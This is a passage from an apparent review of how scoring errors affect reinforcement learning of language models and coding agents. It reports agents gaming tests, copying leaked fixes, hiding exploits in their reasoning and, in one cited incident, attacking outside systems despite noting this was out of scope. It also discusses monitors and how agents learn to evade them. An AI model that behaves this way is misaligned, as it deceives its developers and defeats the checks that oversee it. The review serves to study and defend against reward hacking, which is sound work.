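Zhang then examined the programs behind the inflated score, the 2,821 in the Qwen runs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Some of the extra tests are faulty. In an exercise on the longest run of capital letters, the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0, when the correct answer is 1. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs under written rules and classed 47.57% as truly wrong, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the figure was 68.84% before Zhang refined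 the rules to excuse more programs.

#### Predicting the leaks

An audit that took little compute predicted which exercises would produce false positives during training. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and ran the original and extra tests on them. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones, so if 10 pass and 4 of those fail, it is 0.4. Across 216 exercises, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on exercises the audit marked as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

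This is useful for anyone with limited time to repair tests, because about half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 exercises. But the audit needs a stricter set of tests for comparison, which a company's own repository may not have.

#### Why the model didn't get worse

GRPO gives a wrong program that passes the tests the same advantage as a correct one in the same group, so the advantage does not favour the wrong one. A group can reinforce only wrong code if all its passing programs are wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass. The mistakes also varied. On the exercise with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce.

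Zhang concludes that the leaky tests mostly accepted mistakes that the models were already making. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Experiments with deliberately corrupted scores show that scoring errors are more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them.

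Two other small models gave similar results. The audit's correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 0.70 for Llama 3.2 1B, and 45.37% and 62.78% of their false positives, respectively, were truly wrong. Zhang also trained both models for 800 steps, with three repeats each, and found no growth in the share of groups where every passing program was wrong. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a modest rise, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

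The experiment does not rule out harm at a larger scale. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the exercises were single short functions, and the longer runs reused the same 250 exercises. A coding agent that works for hours in a large repository has many more ways to satisfy a weak test, and nightly updates could continue far beyond 800 steps. Five repeats are also too few to reliably detect a loss between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and a loss of one point per update would soon matter if it accumulated.

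### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

Tests can correctly check what the code does and still miss much of what its owners want. A patch for the return window might pass every test but copy the same calculation into five files, so the next programmer who changes the calculation will have to find and edit all five copies.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with code review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, ran an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR also reviewed the patches for missing tests and documentation, formatting errors and poor code. Often the code worked but could not easily have been used as it was.

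In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified repositories reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

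Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24.2 points below their test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some rejections were about style or project conventions, but maintainers also found patches that broke other code or failed to solve the issue. The opposite error, a valid patch failing the tests, seemed rare. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one of those issues. That result is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, since OpenAI had selected the tasks that its model struggled with.

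METR acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, and code quality had been improving from one Claude model to the next.

When an agent learns from test scores, a tidy patch and a messy one that both pass get the same advantage, so training doesn't directly favor the tidy one. Using maintainers' verdicts as the score would favor it, but would take up maintainers' time and add a good deal of noise, since they turn down 32% of the human patches that their own projects accepted.

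## Training on scores that are deliberately wrong

Nobody knows exactly how many wrong patches a real test suite accepts, so it is hard to tell how much those errors harm training. Several research groups avoid this problem by using tasks that a program can score almost perfectly. They corrupt the scores at a rate they choose and compare the resulting model with one trained on the correct scores.

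### How much of the score survives

Take a scorer whose mistakes depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. A success earns 1 unless the scorer wrongly rejects it, so its average score is 1 minus the false negative rate (FN). A failure earns 0 unless the scorer wrongly accepts it, so its average score is the false positive rate (FP). The usable part of the score is the difference between the two averages, which is the Youden index:

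J = (1 − FN) − FP

Gupta and Joshi quote error rates for two scorers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule checker, which compares the final answer with an answer key, had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so its J is 1 − 0.104 − 0 = 0.896. A judge model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, so its J is 1 − 0.162 − 0.336 = 0.502.

Suppose a model solves a quarter of the problems and the judge scores 1,000 of its answers. The judge accepts about 210 of the 250 right answers and 252 of the 750 wrong ones, so more than half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Training can still help, because the judge is about two and a half times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard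 deviation of the scores. For this model, with large groups, that gap is 2.31 with a perfect scorer, 2.15 with the rule checker and 1.01 with the judge.

### When learning slows and when it reverses

From that gap, Rad and colleagues derive how the probability of a wrong answer, p, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the rule is:

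dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is exactly zero, the model drifts without improving. Scoring errors that leave J positive therefore change how fast the model learns, but wrong answers still die out. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

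To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python exercises, using unit tests as the correct scorer and flipping the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times with groups of eight. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the held-out exercises on its first attempt.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
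| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as the formula requires. They don't establish that a noisy scorer eventually trains a model as well as a perfect one, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models trained with noisy scorers were still behind. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than the formula suggests. Rad and colleagues offer the partial explanation that a worsening model may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically score 0, so the real J was probably lower than the value they set.

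The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the false positives did more harm. The standard deviation probably explains much of this difference. On an exercise that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the scorer with 70% false positives passes about 74% of answers, so a passing answer gets only a small advantage. The scorer with 70% false negatives passes about 4%, so a passing answer gets a large one. In groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 0.60 with the false positives and 0.75 with the false negatives.

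That order could reverse late in training. Once most answers are right, the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² with training time t if the scorer gives no false negatives, but only as 1/t if it gives some. Rad and colleagues say their experiment supports this calculation, but the scorer with no false negatives, which the calculation favours, did worse.

### How much random error a model tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions, so J was −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest, an average of 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when every score was correct. When the scores on half the questions were reversed, the average J was zero and the model didn't learn.

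Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant. It collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, although the average J was still 0.4.

The pattern of the errors matters too. In Plesner's experiments with unit tests, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise, reversing all the scores in up to 15% of the groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of the individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that individual flips break up unanimous groups. If all eight attempts are right and each score has a 10% chance of flipping, the group has a 57% chance of no longer being unanimous. Training then penalises the correct answers whose scores flipped. If the scorer reverses all eight scores, they still match, and the group produces no update.

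Training settings can also turn a delay into a lasting loss. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting version. Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles where the score and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point closer to the starting model, so extra training alone may not close the gap. El Mansouri's experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, and random flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. But those experiments also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

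Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random scores, compared with 29.1 when trained on correct ones. This result doesn't fit the role of J. Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random scores improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A large gain for a Qwen model on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the scores.

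### Errors the model can learn to trigger

All these experiments introduced errors regardless of what the model wrote. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random. Systematic errors depend on the task or on the model's output, so a model may learn to trigger or avoid them. If the shop's refund check loses its database connection in 10% of episodes and returns 0, the error is random because the agent can't change how often this happens. A check that accepts any refund makes a systematic error, and the agent can earn a 1 every time by refunding the whole order.

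Their task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps using DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, with four sampled answers per question. In each run they added a different error to the checker, then tested the trained models on 500 new questions, 16 times each. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

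| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

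When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its response with that word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program that was never run and made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

When the checker accepted near misses, training plateaued because by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and the answers in nearly every group got the same score. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses only when they fell on one side of the right answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so its initial J was higher, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo.

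Systematic false negatives did much less damage. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every response in English, so J started close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repetitive English words.

### Why J misses the collapse

The "python" checker never rejects a right answer, so its J is 1 minus the false positive rate and can't fall below zero. Accuracy should therefore never have fallen, according to Rad and colleagues' formula. But the derivation of J assumed that every failure has the same chance of passing, whereas here a failure passes if and only if it contains "python".

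Training favours the ways of answering that score higher. At the start, Qwen's ordinary arithmetic scored about 0.2 on average, because it was right about a fifth of the time, while a fake program scored 1 every time. As the fake programs spread, the false positive rate rose towards 100% and J fell towards zero, so the scores no longer favoured a return to ordinary arithmetic. An audit before training would have found few fake programs and a high J.

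To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues use two measurements from the untrained model. One is how often the trigger appears. The other is the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect scorer. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the others in their group. They trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger, and describe four of them in detail:

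| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "To the result" usually appears in the middle of a correct calculation, so rewarding it left most of the arithmetic intact. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to appear with wrong answers. Learning from correct answers reduced its use before the false reward could reinforce it.

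Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the loss of accuracy follows frequency times conditional advantage. That product shows which way, and how strongly, correct scores would push the phrase, but it doesn't rank the harm in these four cases. The product is −0.017 for the phrase that caused a collapse, −0.008 for the harmless one, and +0.011 and +0.033 for the two that caused plateaus. A small negative product is safe but a larger one can cause a collapse, so it is better to look at frequency and conditional advantage separately.

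The trigger's reliability also matters. When the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with correct scores. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that advantage is calculated with a perfect scorer and doesn't depend on how often the rule fires. More likely, a fake program then earns only 0.5 on average, and ordinary arithmetic soon earns more. The result at 80% fits this explanation. Qwen began to collapse, started to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the clean run.

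A flaw that ruins one model's training can also be harmless to another model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in training, so it learned as if the checker had no flaw. The shop could therefore use a flawed refund check safely for months, until an updated agent starts doing the one thing the check wrongly accepts.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the shop knows its scorer's error rates, it can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each score with:

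corrected score = (score − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

For the MATH-500 judge, an accepted answer gets a corrected score of (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = 1.32 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.336)/0.502 = −0.67. Corrected scores average 1 for right answers, which pass 83.8% of the time, and 0 for wrong answers, which pass 33.6% of the time. The correction also adds noise, because the scores for accepted and rejected answers differ by 1/J, which is 10 when J is 0.1.

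The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, FN. It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by FN and the update from each rejected answer by FN − 1. For the judge, those weights are +0.162 and −0.838. Right answers then get an average weight of zero, and wrong ones get −J. On average, training therefore works only by lowering the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of right answers because the probabilities must add to 1.

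Both corrections are linear functions of the score, so they have no effect in GRPO's usual formula, which subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalised advantage. Egashira and colleagues say the correction effectively changes the learning rate. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which uncorrected updates already have the right direction whenever J is positive.

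Cai and colleagues' experiments suggest that the benefit can be larger than that. In one test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the false positive rate was 20% and the false negative rate was 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. J was well above zero for both formats, but uncorrected training lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The gains were smaller with a real rule checker. They estimated its false negative rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small judge model, and training with the forward correction then beat training with the uncorrected checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

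Training on mathematics with uncorrected noisy scores also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, the model kept its original accuracy. For an agent that has to keep its old skills through many updates, this forgetting could matter more than slower progress on the new task.

Both corrections assume that the error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer that passes because of a trigger receives the same corrected score as a right one. If the shop's check accepts whole-order refunds, for example, correcting for the overall false positive rate won't discourage the model from issuing them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on an answer's style, and recommend repairing the scorer as well. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive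 that the model could exploit.

Occasional correct scores help more with that problem. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, and most of the runs that had plateaued were then only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

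### How the conflicting results fit together

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of scoring errors, some of which seem to contradict each other. Lv and Plesner found that models cope well with imperfect scores, while Zhu and Kang titled their 2026 paper *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the kind of error. Lv and Plesner reversed scores at random, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with the model's own wrong answers, so the scorer rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when the whole key was wrong. The forward correction didn't help even when it used the true error rates.

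In Gupta and Joshi's account, random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result when the budget is fixed or the run includes a KL penalty. False positives that the model can learn to produce cause plateaus or collapse, even if they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm, as with the leaky tests in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment. Errors are easier to classify this way after training than before it, because whether a model can exploit an error depends partly on what it already tends to write. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own output at the start and end of training. They also recommend testing judge models with inputs designed to fool them, since some judges accept empty answers or stock phrases.

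Most of the evidence comes from single answers to mathematics problems or short programs. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of scoring errors in agents, although the SWE-Gym audit described earlier trained a coding agent on faulty and repaired tasks. An agent with a terminal or a customer database can do far more than write a particular word, and some of its actions can change the scorer itself.

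## Agents that exploit the scorer

Some agents raise their scores by copying a leaked answer or interfering with the test program. This is reward hacking, which differs from a mistake that happens to pass. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment, most of the wrong programs that the leaky tests accepted contained errors the model was already making before training. An exploit makes sense only as a way to get a score. In the shop, an agent that misreads the order and refunds $130 has made a mistake, while one that writes a $40 entry into the refunds table without sending any money has exploited the check.

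An agent scored by a test suite can find a leaked solution, such as a later version of the software that already contains the fix. It can alter the check so that failures count as passes. It can also write code that handles only the test inputs, like the patch in Rajan's audit that consisted of a table of 16 database queries.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two large models, found that when the score came only from tests, agents increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed input checks or changed settings that mattered only to the evaluation. This behaviour is hard to classify because an agent might do it to satisfy tests it can't see, without any clear plan to cheat.

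Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, count a program as an exploit only if it contains a trick from a list of known ones, passes the ordinary test and fails a stricter test on the same inputs. This avoids guessing at intentions. They require both the trick and the failure because the code containing the trick may never run, and the stricter test may reject a program for an unrelated reason. The definition misses any trick not on the list.

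### What developers found in their own training

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of task at once. In one kind, called CodeWorld, the agent must build a complete software feature. During one early run, exploits appeared in 12.33% of all CodeWorld episodes and 42.84% of the rewarded ones. The share of episodes that earned a reward was therefore 1.75 times what it would have been if those with exploits had earned nothing. Typically, the agent found a leftover copy of the finished feature elsewhere on the machine.

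The team removed the leftover copies and any project history that revealed a fix, and protected the test files from changes by the agent. They don't give a matching rate for the repaired environments, so it's unclear how much the repairs helped.

The team gives more detail about another repair, to office tasks that a judge model helped to score. The judge was too lenient about malformed tool calls. One episode got a full score even though the software had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office episode in the batch contained rejected calls, and the average reward soon collapsed. The team went back to an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 for each formatting error, but performance deteriorated again at step 146. Shortening the episodes helped until step 187. The team then made the first malformed call end the episode with a score of zero, and training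 stayed stable through step 270. All of this could have happened without the agent trying to exploit the judge.

Xiaomi searched for weaknesses more systematically. In its early experiments, agents that had to fix a bug in an old version of public software often looked for the published fix. Xiaomi cleaned the environments, blocked network access and told agents not to retrieve existing solutions. It then ran a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits, and this agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen during training. Xiaomi kept closing these exploits and rerunning the hack agent until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

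Xiaomi also kept checking during training. For most coding tasks, a judge model compared the attempts in each group. If it confirmed that one had copied a leaked answer, the software changed that attempt's score to zero and recalculated the advantages. Suppose that in a group of 16, four attempts pass honestly and four pass by copying. Xiaomi's advantage is the score minus the group mean, so all eight would initially get +0.5. After the correction, the honest attempts get +0.75 and the copies get −0.25. (A further adjustment for code quality then changes these numbers somewhat.)

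*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training. That is low compared with the early *Maco-RL* run, but each training step used about 25,000 episodes, so 2% would still be about 500 per step. The figure includes only exploits that Xiaomi itself detected. Vals AI, which evaluates models, published a post titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If the title is right, it is hard to reconcile with the hack agent's final search, unless the two concern different sets of tasks.

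### Searching for answers that aren't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for a leaked answer even when none exists. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Eight models and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each task three times. They had no network access, and Gui had removed all later project history from the environment. The models could read the code and propose a fix but could not edit anything.

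Gui counted attempts to reach later versions of the code, recover deleted history or search the rest of the machine for an answer, but not routine browsing of the project's history or remembering a fix from training. Nearly every model made such attempts, and they tended to be more common on harder tasks.

On nine of the last ten tasks, 35 of the 72 model-task pairs included at least one attempt to search for an answer. The tenth task is excluded because it involved repairing a build system, which can legitimately require searching through installed packages. Two MiniMax models searched for an answer on eight of the nine tasks, five other models did so on three to five, and Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Each pair covers three runs, so the share of individual runs with an attempt could be much lower.

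MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the two models that Xiaomi trained with these precautions, searched on three of the nine tasks. The precautions may have kept most exploits from earning a reward during training without stopping the model from looking for them.

Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the study didn't train any models, so it can't rule out other explanations. Programmers also normally check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and a customer who wants working software may be glad to get a copied fix. But in training, an agent that copies a fix earns a full score without learning to fix bugs that nobody has solved yet.

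### When exploits make a measurement useless

METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faulty test software, extracted solutions it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

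R&D World gives the three estimates that METR obtained:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures, which could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it honestly. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them throws away data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

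A company that updates its agent every week can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the shop's score rises from 68% to 70%, but 2% of the new version's episodes passed by using exploits that the old version never used, the agent hasn't improved.

Agents can also go well outside the task to learn about the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August investigation found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) points out that the agents went ahead even though they had noted in their own reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

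### Whether exploits lead to other misconduct

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) gives the most worrying evidence that learning to exploit a scorer can lead to broader misconduct. Researchers taught a model about possible exploits and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to exploit the environments, and it also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious users and attempt to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made its chat answers look fine, but the misconduct persisted in agent tasks.

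Khursheed and colleagues found much less spread. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded exploits. They measured the result with ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so only an exploit can pass.

Without the training on rules, the model's exploit rate on one part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on rules also learned to exploit the tests, even when about a quarter of the later training rewarded following the rules. But they remained about half as likely as the model without rules training to exploit simple writing tasks, which were very unlike the coding environments. Harmful behaviour in a separate agent evaluation rose only slightly, and severe misconduct stayed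 near zero. One model lied more afterwards, but training on ordinary bug fixes also increased lying, so the exploits may not have been the cause.

The two studies used different models, training methods and environments, and any of these could explain why their results differ. Khursheed and colleagues tested a single 20-billion-parameter model and trained it only with LoRA adapters. Their result shows that exploits don't always lead to severe misconduct, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

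An agent can also pick up bad behaviour through its memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memories can weaken an agent's safety behaviour even when its weights stay the same. In one example, a customer service agent learns to offer refunds nobody asked for, because refunds tended to get good ratings.

Hu and colleagues show how exploits can spread this way between agents. They trained small open models with a leaky test program until the models learned exploits. They then gave other agents, which had not had this training, examples of the resulting programs that the leaky tests had accepted. After ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 84.9% of its own programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. Exploits also spread when agents stored their programs and test results in a shared memory, though to fewer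 models.

Suppose agents keep learning from one another's accepted programs, and a small share x of those programs contain an exploit. If an agent sees k examples, the chance that one of them is an exploit is about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent then produces an exploit of its own, and u the chance that it passes honestly when it sees no exploits. Exploits then make up about kxθ of its attempts and honest passes about u, so the share of exploits among accepted programs changes from x to roughly:

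(kθ/u) × x

Exploits spread if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, where k is the number of examples the agent sees, θ is the chance of copying an exploit, and u is the fraction of tasks the agent solves honestly. With five examples and a 4% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.4 when the agent solves half its tasks honestly and 2 when it solves a tenth. A memory of accepted solutions is therefore riskiest on hard tasks, where there are few honest solutions to dilute the exploits. In experiments on hard tasks, some chains of agents kept using an exploit long after its original source had left. In one chain, the comments justifying the exploit also became more persuasive.

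### Ways to limit the damage

One approach, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploits are acceptable. In Anthropic's study, this prevented the wider misconduct, possibly because the model then had less reason to associate exploits with breaking rules. But the model still learns the exploits, so its score remains a poor measure of its skill. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a study in which training on documents that described exploits as acceptable failed to prevent the wider misconduct.

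Hu and colleagues gave models instructions that ranged from requesting exploits to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the exploits but didn't stop them, and the models often hid or disguised what they were doing in their written reasoning. One small model could recognise the tricks as exploits when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

The most direct remedy is to repair the environment so that the exploit no longer earns a reward. But developers can fix only the flaws they know about, and each new version of the agent may find others. Cursor's coding model Composer, for example, found two exploits while learning from real users. A live product is also harder to isolate than a training environment, because the agent may need access to the internet and real files to do its job.

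Monitoring can catch exploits that repairs miss, but it is also error-prone. Khursheed and colleagues used three Claude models to look for exploits, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest episodes. On tasks based on real software repositories, all three caught a smaller share of exploits by the models trained on rules, apparently because those models used exploits on tasks where exploits were harder to spot.

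Even with a 2% false alarm rate, setting the score of every flagged episode to zero can penalise more honest work than cheating. If 2% of episodes contain exploits and the monitor catches four out of five, it correctly flags 1.6% of all episodes and wrongly flags 1.96%, so more than half of its flags are false. The reviewing agents that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of them let more exploits through when they had test results showing that the program had passed.

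Training an agent on a monitor's verdicts also risks teaching it to hide its exploits. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions. Xiaomi's judge also examines code and test results, but the incentive is similar because an exploit the judge misses still earns a full score. A falling rate of confirmed exploits could therefore mean the agent has stopped cheating or has become harder to catch. Checking a sample with a second monitor, whose verdicts never affect training, would help distinguish the two.

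## A banking agent scored by the final database state

The refund check compares the shop's final records with what they should contain. Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, uses the same kind of check in its τ-bench family of benchmarks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain, and *Learning on the Job* uses that domain to test whether an agent can learn from its scores while its weights stay fixed. Valentin Tablan, Scott Taylor and Kristoffer Bernhem, who wrote *Learning on the Job*, work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

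Each of the 97 tasks is a conversation with a bank customer. GPT-5.2 plays the customer, following a persona and a goal that the agent can't see. The agent has tools for reading and changing the bank's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The score is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Only one task involves a judge model.

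The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to find them by keyword search in about 700 documents. According to Sierra, the documents cover 21 product categories and internal procedures, such as those for disputes and card replacements, and the average task requires information from 18.6 documents. Tablan and colleagues cite a published success rate of about 25% for leading models on a single attempt. Even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best models reached only about 40%, so finding the documents isn't the only difficulty.

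### One rule per episode

Spark starts empty. The agent can search it during a conversation but can't add anything until the conversation is over and the feedback is in, so a confident mistake can't go straight into memory. The same model then rereads the conversation with the feedback and writes one rule of the form "WHEN this situation arises THEN take this action". (It may save other lessons too, but only the rule is mandatory.)

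Tablan and colleagues compared two levels of feedback. The weaker is only a pass-or-fail score. After a success, the rule records the action that decided the outcome, but after a failure it can only name something to avoid, because the score doesn't show what would have worked. The stronger level also provides the correct sequence of actions after each failure and lists where the agent departed from it. The rule must then reproduce the correct action exactly, including product names and amounts, and the software doesn't save it if any of these are missing.

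Outside a benchmark, a customer might provide the verdict by saying the problem is solved, and an employee who later resolves the case might provide the correction. But a real customer can't see the bank's database. Neither can the simulated customers in the same benchmark family whose reactions train the small models discussed later.

### What the agent learned

The agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds, for a total of 388 episodes per condition. A control agent had the same document search but no memory. In the table, the hold rate is the share of successes that the agent repeated on the same task in the next round.

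| Model and feedback | Success rate, all rounds | Successes in round 1 | Successes in round 4 | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 | 7 | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 5 | 14 | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 9 | 23 | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | 24 | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 26 | 48 | 62 | 83% |

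The overall rates understate the final difference because they include the first round, when the agent had no lesson yet about the current task. By the fourth round, Mistral solved twice as many tasks with verdicts as without memory, and more than three times as many with corrections.

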